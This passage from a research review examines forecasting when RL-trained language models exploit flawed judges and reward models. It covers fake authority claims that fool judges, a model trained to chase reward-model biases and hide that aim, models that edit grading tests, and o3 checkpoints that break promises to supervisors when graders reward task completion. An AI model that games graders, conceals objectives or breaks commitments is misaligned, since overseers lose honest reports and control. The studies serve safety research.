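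Lyu and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison between the fine-tuned judge and the model it came from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy learned to fool it in all three runs and learned to fool the original model in only one. Fine-tuning had raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted "{" from 13% to 63%. Testing accuracy on ordinary answers could not reveal this, because a policy hardly ever answers "{" before it learns to cheat. High accuracy does not imply that a judge is easy to fool, since the judge that accepts almost none of the patterns was 98.5% accurate and the policy never learned to fool it.

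### Why exploitation needed hard problems

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns did not spread even with exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's scaling explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem. The average reward is q, so an accepted answer is 1 − q above average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7), gives

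advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The fewer answers the judge accepts, the larger this advantage is. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. A successful exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem. (Reward variance would have suggested no such gap, since q(1 − q) is 0.16 at 20% acceptance and 0.23 at 64%.)

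The formula leaves out the attempts that fail. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate FPR and the starting policy's answers in general at rate q₀, the average advantage of writing the pattern is proportional to

(FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

For the claim of authority, which has an FPR of 61%, this quantity is about 0.98 on hard problems, where the judge accepts 21% of answers. On easy problems, where the judge accepts 64%, it is −0.06, so training would slowly discourage the pattern. Training reinforces an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's ordinary answers. Multiplying this quantity by the propensity raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by correcting the forecasts for easy problems.

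It also explains part of the one failed forecast in the patched runs. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure was a fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. The judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so writing the notice gave the policy almost no advantage. But the corrected score would also have been wrong, because it ranked the claim of proof first and the policy learned the claim of authority.

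Easy tasks don't always protect a policy from learning an exploit. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from the AI training company Prime Intellect, describes runs in which a one-billion-parameter policy was rewarded for following formatting instructions and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy, "silver" reached half of the answers by step 38. When every answer satisfied them from the start, "silver" took 47 or 51 steps to reach that level. It took longer, 58 or 77 steps, when the policy could still gradually improve at the task.

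The two results probably differ because the rewards are structured differently. Lyu and colleagues' judges give a single verdict, so fooling them earns no more than answering correctly. Prime Intellect's runs and CHERRL add a bonus to the task reward. When all the sampled answers succeed at the task, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so GRPO reinforces only what earns it. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether an exploit earns the same reward as a correct answer or an additional one.

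### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first pattern that a policy exploits. The more frequent pattern came first in four of the two-pattern runs. In three of those four, the other pattern began to spread 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by the end. The later pattern's exposure before training had been only 0.9–1.5.

The same formula shows why. When "{" fills almost every answer, the judge's overall acceptance rate approaches its 69% acceptance rate for "{", so the average advantage of "{" approaches zero. The judge accepts "Thought process:" 86% of the time, which still gives it an average advantage of about 0.37, so it spreads if the policy continues to write it occasionally. In the remaining run, the policy had stopped writing "Thought process:" altogether, and "{" stayed.

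In all six runs in which a second pattern spread, the judge accepted it more often than the first. Which pattern spreads first thus depends on both the judge and the starting policy, while which one spreads later depends more on how easily each pattern fools the judge. The policy therefore moves towards the behaviour of an ideal optimiser without a KL penalty, which would write only the highest-scoring answers. Correct answers would score at least as high as any exploit, but the original policy solved only about 17% of the hard problems.

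### When the policy almost never writes the exploit

The experimenters set the propensities themselves, so the study shows that propensity matters but not that such exploits would emerge without seeding. None did in the three unseeded control runs. In the 24 runs with the main judges, no pattern seeded at the lowest dose took over, while two did at the middle dose and seven at the highest. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The forecast still ranked the right pattern first in all 12 runs when the doses replaced the measured propensities.

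These results come from one small policy, 300 training steps and problems with whole-number answers. A larger policy might learn tricks that are not among the 14, and the programs that detect the patterns would not count them.

A pattern with low exposure can also take over. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 did, and this threshold correctly separated eight of the nine runs with the three extra judges. But Prime Intellect also rewarded a policy for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. At the start of training, 0.16% of the policy's answers contained the word, which is an exposure of 0.2 with 128 answers per step. By step 100, 48% did. The learning rate was 100 times as high as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, which may be why so few examples were enough. The starting rate for "Tuesday" may also be based on a single answer, because the published starting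 rates for six different words all match whole numbers out of 640 answers.

Such low rates are hard to measure by ordinary sampling. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate how often a language model would exploit coding tests when it rarely does so. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, then started the original model's reasoning with the first words of the copy's. If an opening leads to an exploit 10% of the time, and the original would write that opening once in a million attempts, that opening contributes one exploit per ten million attempts. Adding up the contributions of many openings should give the total rate.

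Early in training, however, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. Most of the first exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, and the copy's openings did not lead to those exploits. The trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful, perfectly separating six cases in which exploitation later became common from ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made the task easy, and all the training was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

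### Simulating the training run

Exposure compares flaws under the same training settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) takes one known flaw and forecasts the onset of cheating under different settings. In its main experiment, the policy solves programming problems but can also earn full reward by writing its own, easier test. Onset is the first training step at which at least half of the answers cheat.

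How often the starting policy cheats is not enough to predict the onset of exploitation. One policy that cheated more than another at the start took longer to reach it. The order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate all changed the timing, even with the same starting policy.

SimHack is a statistical model of training and contains no language model. For every problem, it stores the probability that the policy solves it, cheats or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws random answers from these probabilities, computes their advantages as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for all problems. In simplified form, the update is

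new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens what the policy already does on a problem, and β captures the spread of behaviour from other problems. Both depend on the answers drawn in that step. Deng and colleagues estimate this dependence from real training runs, then simulate each new setting 100 times to get a range of possible onsets.

They fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight settings for a four-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each setting to predict five others did worse, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Repeated runs of one setting can differ considerably, so the median of five is a noisy estimate.

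Both methods have an error of exactly zero in one of the eight settings, probably because cheating never reached 50% there. When that happens, the paper records the last step as the onset. Excluding this setting raises the average errors to 12.9% and 26.9%.

SimHack's forecasts were good enough to help choose the order of training problems. Deng and colleagues designed several orders and picked four that SimHack predicted would delay cheating. In real training, cheating began almost twice as late, on average, as with four standard orders. Putting easy problems first made cheating start earlier. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come at the end, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. This explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' results on difficulty.

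The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so SimHack could save compute if it avoids at least three of the larger runs. This estimate leaves out the compute used to measure the starting policy, for which the researchers give no figure. They sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about 17 times as many answers as an average training run in their dataset produced.

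SimHack doesn't examine the reward's internals. It needs a program that detects the exploit and reference runs in which the exploit spread, so it cannot predict that a policy will exploit a flaw nobody knows about.

### Combining policies trained on other rewards

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) try to preview everything a policy would learn from a new reward, without naming any traits in advance. They begin with several policies that others have already trained from the same starting policy, each on a different reward.

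The method follows from the exponential formula for the ideal policy. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, then the scores add up inside the exponential, and the ideal policy is a product:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × (π₁(y)/π₀(y))^α₁ × (π₂(y)/π₀(y))^α₂ × …

Suppose training for correctness makes one answer four times as likely relative to another, and training for brevity makes it half as likely. Training on a reward that gives each goal a weight of one half would then make it √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.4, times as likely. PoEM approximates this by applying the rule to each token in turn, and produces complete answers that a developer can read.

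The weights for a new reward model are rarely known, so Hamidieh and colleagues estimate them. They use the reward model to score several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, then fit the weights that best reproduce those scores from the existing policies' implicit rewards. In tests on rule-based rewards, about 100 prompts gave nearly the same weights. The method uses the reward model's scores but not its internals.

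On mathematics problems, PoEM's preview was tested against policies trained on rewards for correctness and short answers, mixed in three proportions. The preview came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policies' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. The best single existing policy was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. For mixtures of reward models, the preview achieved 78–108% of the reward gained by real training.

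A preview can correctly forecast a trained policy's reward but still be wrong about its behaviour. When the existing policies came from DPO, the previews had similar rewards to the trained policies, but the preview's distribution of answers was closer than the starting policy's to that of the trained policy in only 13 of 32 cases.

For rewards that are not mixtures of the old ones, the researchers compute a coverage score, the share of the variation in the new scores that the existing policies' implicit rewards explain. They count a forecast as a bad failure if it neither recovered half of the gain in reward nor ended closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Three of the 23 forecasts with good coverage failed badly, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. In one test, the researchers used five policies trained on small reward models to predict the result of training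 on an eight-billion-parameter model from the same family. The forecast was closer to the trained policy than the policy from a second training run was. The small models probably had much the same preferences as the large one, since each of the five policies achieved most of the reward by itself.

The researchers also found that policies trained on different rewards changed in more similar ways than the rewards would suggest. For each of ten varied reward models, the other nine could explain a median of 50% of the variation in its scores, while the other nine policies could explain 88% of the changes in the corresponding policy. Some of a reward model's preferences may therefore have little effect on what the policy learns, possibly because only a few directions in the starting policy are easy to strengthen. The policies in these tests had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the gap between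 rewards and policies was smaller when the researchers measured it on the trained policies' own answers.

PoEM is least reliable where safety researchers most need a forecast. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested it on unintended effects and warn that a rare exploit missing from the scored sample could ruin the forecast without lowering the coverage score. With a weak KL penalty, an exploit that initially appears in 0.1% of answers can dominate the ideal policy, but a sample of 400 answers would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

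### What a reading of the internals would have to add

Lyu and colleagues start from a list of flaws, and SimHack starts from a single known flaw. PoEM needs no list, but it can miss flaws that don't appear in its sample. Examining a judge's or reward model's internals would be most useful if it revealed flaws that nobody had listed.

Reading the wrong answers that the judge accepts may be enough to find the flaws that a short training run would find. This requires a reliable way to check the answers, but no list of patterns or interpretability tools. An exposure of 1.92 means that 0.75% of the starting policy's answers are exploits that the judge accepts, which would be about 30 of the 4,000 answers that Lyu and colleagues sampled for each starting policy and difficulty level. Someone reading the accepted wrong answers would still have to separate repeated tricks from the judge's ordinary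 mistakes.

Examining the judge's internals could help more when no such check exists, as with advice or creative writing, or when a flaw is too rare to appear in a sample. It might also help predict later takeovers, which depend on what fools the judge most easily rather than on what the policy writes at the start.

However, searches that don't look inside the reward model can also find new flaws. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found the preference for triple spaces this way. *RewardExplainer* takes its candidates from pairs of answers on which the reward model disagrees with people. To show an advantage, methods that use the reward model's internals would have to find flaws that such searches miss, with similar effort.

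The judges in Lyu and colleagues' study also lack the single scoring layer that makes reward models convenient to interpret. Most of them write out their reasoning and then a verdict, so a researcher would have to trace what makes the accepting verdict more likely. The researcher would then have to turn any suspicious feature into an actual text, because only a text has a false-positive rate and a propensity. Many of these texts would have almost no exposure.

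The published audit of the seven judges would allow a good test that none of these studies has tried. One of the newer judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepts "{" on 85% of problems but accepts almost none of the other patterns. Researchers who had not seen the audit could look for this flaw in the model's internals, while others with the same computing budget searched without using the internals.

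## A policy that learned to pursue whatever reward models favour

Exposure, covariance and best-of-n selection all predict one trait at a time. But a policy that has information about what graders like could learn from its rewards to act on that information in general. It would then also show traits that training had never rewarded.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to pursue whatever reward models favour, as a test case for auditors who had to work out what was wrong with it. The researchers call this aim reward-model sycophancy, which means showing whatever behaviours the policy believes reward models score highly, even when it also has information that users dislike them. "Belief" here means information that the policy can report and that affects what it does.

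Suppose training rewards chocolate in recipes. One policy might learn to put chocolate in recipes, and another might learn to do whatever reward models favour, including adding chocolate. Their recipes would look the same during training. If both then read that reward models favour the word "riveting", only the second would start using it.

### Fifty-two invented biases

The researchers made up 52 biases and presented them as the findings of a fictional Oxford University study. According to this study, reward models favour chocolate in recipes, even where it is unsuitable, population figures after country names, and a style of variable name that Python programmers usually avoid, and they penalise advice to see a doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents set in this fictional world, including blog posts, paper abstracts and company memos. The researchers stressed in its instructions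 that users did not share these preferences.

The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. Haiku is a smaller Anthropic model that had already had ordinary training as an assistant. On multiple-choice questions about the study, the average probability it gave to the correct answer rose from 42% to 90%.

In a second stage, they trained the policy to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five:

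- using a colour word in Spanish answers
- adding a verse about the poem itself after a requested poem
- complimenting the user in Chinese answers
- leaving climate change out of discussions of the environment
- telling users to call 911 if they witness a crime, in any answer about law

This stage began with supervised fine-tuning. To generate the training data, the researchers told the model to maximise its reward model score and let it plan each answer in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, dropped conversations in which a held-out bias could have applied, and fine-tuned the policy on the remaining 74,177 answers.

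The researchers then trained the policy with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Another language model checked each answer for the 47 biases, and the policy earned points for those it showed. The researchers did not use real reward models because these penalise answers that exploit the invented biases. They therefore knew exactly what was rewarded, and the five held-out biases earned no points.

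### Traits that training never rewarded

To measure a bias, the researchers took the answers in which it could have appeared and counted the share in which it did. The averages were:

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

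The first row is above zero because ordinary answers sometimes contain colour words or chocolate. The held-out biases rose more than the trained ones, but the two groups contain different traits, so the sizes of the increases are hard to compare.

When the researchers repeated the second stage without the documents, the held-out biases rose only from 17% to 20%. The documents alone had also brought them to only 20%, so the large increase needed both stages. Two other choices of held-out biases gave similar results. However, the documents alone had a small effect partly because each one followed a marker during training, which tied its content to texts with that marker. Without the marker, the documents alone did make the biases more common.

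The fine-tuning data also contained a few answers with held-out biases that the filter had missed. To test whether these answers explained the result, the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and began reinforcement learning right after training on the documents. The held-out biases still became more common.

In this version, training could also reinforce held-out biases alongside trained ones, because the researchers did not remove answers containing held-out biases during reinforcement learning. If a Portuguese poem has too many exclamation marks (a trained bias) and ends with a verse about itself (a held-out one), the reward for the exclamation marks reinforces both, as the covariance formula implies. Most of the documents concentrate on a single bias, so Marks, Treutlein and colleagues think the two kinds would most likely occur together because the policy associates both with high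 scores from reward models.

A forecaster could detect such a correlation by sampling the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. These samples would not show how training on one kind of prompt affects answers to another. The exponential formula treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so rewarding chocolate in recipes can also change how the policy answers questions about law.

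A second test used biases that were not in the documents. The policy read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a newly discovered preference, such as for code blocks or the word "riveting". It then answered a question about a different article. For comparison, the researchers attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. At first, the policy followed preferences about as often when they were attributed to reward models as when they were attributed to the other groups, but during the second stage it came to follow those attributed to reward models more often.

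That is better evidence of a general aim, because a policy that had only learned a list of biases would not be expected to adopt new ones. But the preference for reward models also grew in policies that had never seen the documents, though by less on average. The researchers could not explain why it grew in those policies.

### Internal features for reward model biases

The researchers trained an autoencoder with a million features on the policy's middle layer. The training text was almost all ordinary pretraining data, with about one fictional document in every 10,000 sequences. Several features responded to passages about reward model biases.

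Some of these features were also active in ordinary conversations. Across 100 general questions, two were active at the token that opens the assistant's turn 96% and 91% of the time. So information connected with reward model biases was present before the policy had written anything. The researchers suggest that the policy stores information about the assistant's character at this token, but they formed this hypothesis after seeing the result. Another 81 features were active there at least 90% of the time.

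Features of this kind also appeared in answers that showed the biases. In six examples, three with trained biases and three with held-out ones, the most active such feature ranked between 18th and 62nd out of a million. The held-out examples never mention reward models, and searching for training documents with similar meanings usually does not connect such examples with the fictional study. This suggests that the features reflect a link the policy had learned rather than similar wording.

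To test whether the features affected the answers, the researchers changed each one's activation and measured

log P(biased text | activation × (1 + α)) − log P(biased text | activation × (1 − α))

With α = 4, a reward-bias feature ranked among the 63 features with the largest effects, ignoring sign, in all six examples. But this setting compares five times the normal activation with minus three times, and a feature's activation is never negative in normal operation. With α = 1, which compares double the normal activation with zero, no reward-bias feature ranked in the top 100 in three of the examples. Strengthening the feature also often made the biased text less likely, the opposite of the expected effect, and the researchers do not know why. They chose the settings after seeing results. The test links the features to the biased answers but does not establish how the features influence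 those answers.

These measurements come from the finished policy, so they help explain its behaviour but did not forecast it. The audit suggests that a forecaster might have found a clue in the training data. Three teams had samples of that data, and all three discovered the aim by finding the fictional documents. One researcher needed only 90 minutes, starting from an internal feature. A simple semantic search for the phrase that researcher had typed would have ranked a fictional document 20th. The fourth team could only talk to the policy, which had also learned to hide its aim, and identified fewer than 15% of the biases.

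### The replication on Llama

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used the same documents but replaced the second stage with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled four answers from a model instructed to maximise its reward model score and two without that instruction. They used the two answers with the most biases as the chosen responses and the two with the fewest as the rejected ones. They held out five of the 51 biases by removing data in which these appeared or could have appeared.

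They tested five trained and five held-out biases on 100 prompts each, using requests where the bias would be clearly out of place, such as adding chocolate to French onion soup. DPO made both groups of biases more common. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone also made the trained biases more common, but it made the held-out ones rarer than they were after training on the documents.

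Sheshadri and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the difference. Their filter may have let through some answers in which a held-out bias could have appeared but did not. Imitating these answers teaches the policy to leave the bias out. With DPO, the policy learns from the contrast between two answers, so it learns nothing about the bias if both answers lack it. Whether the policy generalised to unrewarded traits therefore depended on the training method as well as on the data and the policy's beliefs.

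The test with news articles was less successful. After training, Llama favoured reward models' preferences over people's only slightly more than before, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In Haiku, the difference had grown by 11 percentage points. Llama may have learned to apply the biases in the documents as a group without learning to follow reward models' preferences in general.

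The researchers also examined Llama with an existing autoencoder that had not been trained on the fictional documents. One feature was active both on those documents and where the policy gave needless population figures, added decimal places, recommended films or told users to vote. This suggests that the policy used a shared feature for these unrelated habits. But in the original Llama, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, and sometimes to AI, so its usual label would not have suggested reward models. The researchers do not report intervening on the feature.

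*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested the same Llama policy with an add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviours. The policy's answers to 100 general questions described 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one it had acquired by generalisation. They never mentioned trying to get high reward model scores, possibly because the policy had been trained to be secretive. The result also shows that a fairly long list of behaviours can omit the aim that connects them.

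### Forecasting from beliefs about the grader

Haiku's reward favoured 47 traits and ignored five. A researcher who understood that reward perfectly and forecast each trait separately would have predicted no change in the five, but they rose from 34% to 45% during reinforcement learning alone. Examining a real reward model would have been even more misleading, because real reward models penalise answers with those traits.

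A forecast from the Llama preference data would probably have failed as well. The filter had removed the held-out biases from both chosen and rejected answers, so counting those traits would have shown little or no difference between the two. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of internal features might have done better if the shared feature was already more active in the chosen answers. But someone would still have had to work out why a feature for chemistry and technology was more active in those answers.

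A forecaster needs to know what a policy like this believes about its grader, which may be easy to find out. When asked directly about the Oxford study, the finished Haiku policy could list all 52 biases. Predicting whether the policy will act on such beliefs is harder, since Haiku already knew about the biases after training on the documents but showed them little more often than before.

The main reservation is that the researchers taught the policy about this aim. The fictional documents described language models that learn to exploit reward model errors, and the fine-tuning answers came from a model told to maximise its score. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues call this explicit discussion of the aim a significant limitation, because they expect real models' objectives to emerge from a mixture of training data that may never state them. Their experiment shows that a policy can learn to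 pursue whatever reward models favour, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning produces this aim.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, looked for a similar aim in a real training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a program that runs tests on code, or a monitor.

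Like the Anthropic researchers, they changed the models' beliefs with fictional documents. Their documents described only what graders and other parties prefer, never how models respond, so the models had no example behaviour to imitate.

Changing one belief turned out not to be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to EU law, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on the reverse, then computed

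grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f)

If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers averaged results over several tests in log-odds instead of percentages, so that a rise from 1% to 3% counts about as much as one from 40% to 67%.

The researchers compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations. They used three styles, each a choice with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Testing all six pairs of parties with each style in two directions required 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint.

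Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints simply absorbed documents better, that should have affected all the pairs. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed in the other two.

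To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

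They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing the tests that graded their code. The average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points in the gpt-oss-120b cheater, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it was 15 points compared with 2. In their summary post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they point out that such cheating can be a narrow habit, learned without any representation of the grader. If the models had learned only that habit, new beliefs about quotation marks or loops should have made no difference.

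The most striking result concerns honesty. A model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
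|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so most of the difference came from the other belief. When the late checkpoint learned that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly kept its promise, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Both figures for the early checkpoint are well below its original rate, perhaps because any documents about honesty remind it of promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

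This partly answers the reservation about the Anthropic experiment, because the o3 run was not designed to teach the aim. But it was a single run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure. The grader in the coding documents checks code automatically, so the results may not apply to policies trained against a reward model of human preferences.

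The measurement could help a forecaster decide how much to trust a trait-by-trait forecast. If the starting policy has a large grader gap, the forecaster needs to check both the reward model and the policy's beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest tracking the gap during training as an early warning that the grader is rewarding something its developers did not intend, but they have not yet tested this use. Finding no reward-seeking would also be hard to interpret, because they had to revise the documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable.
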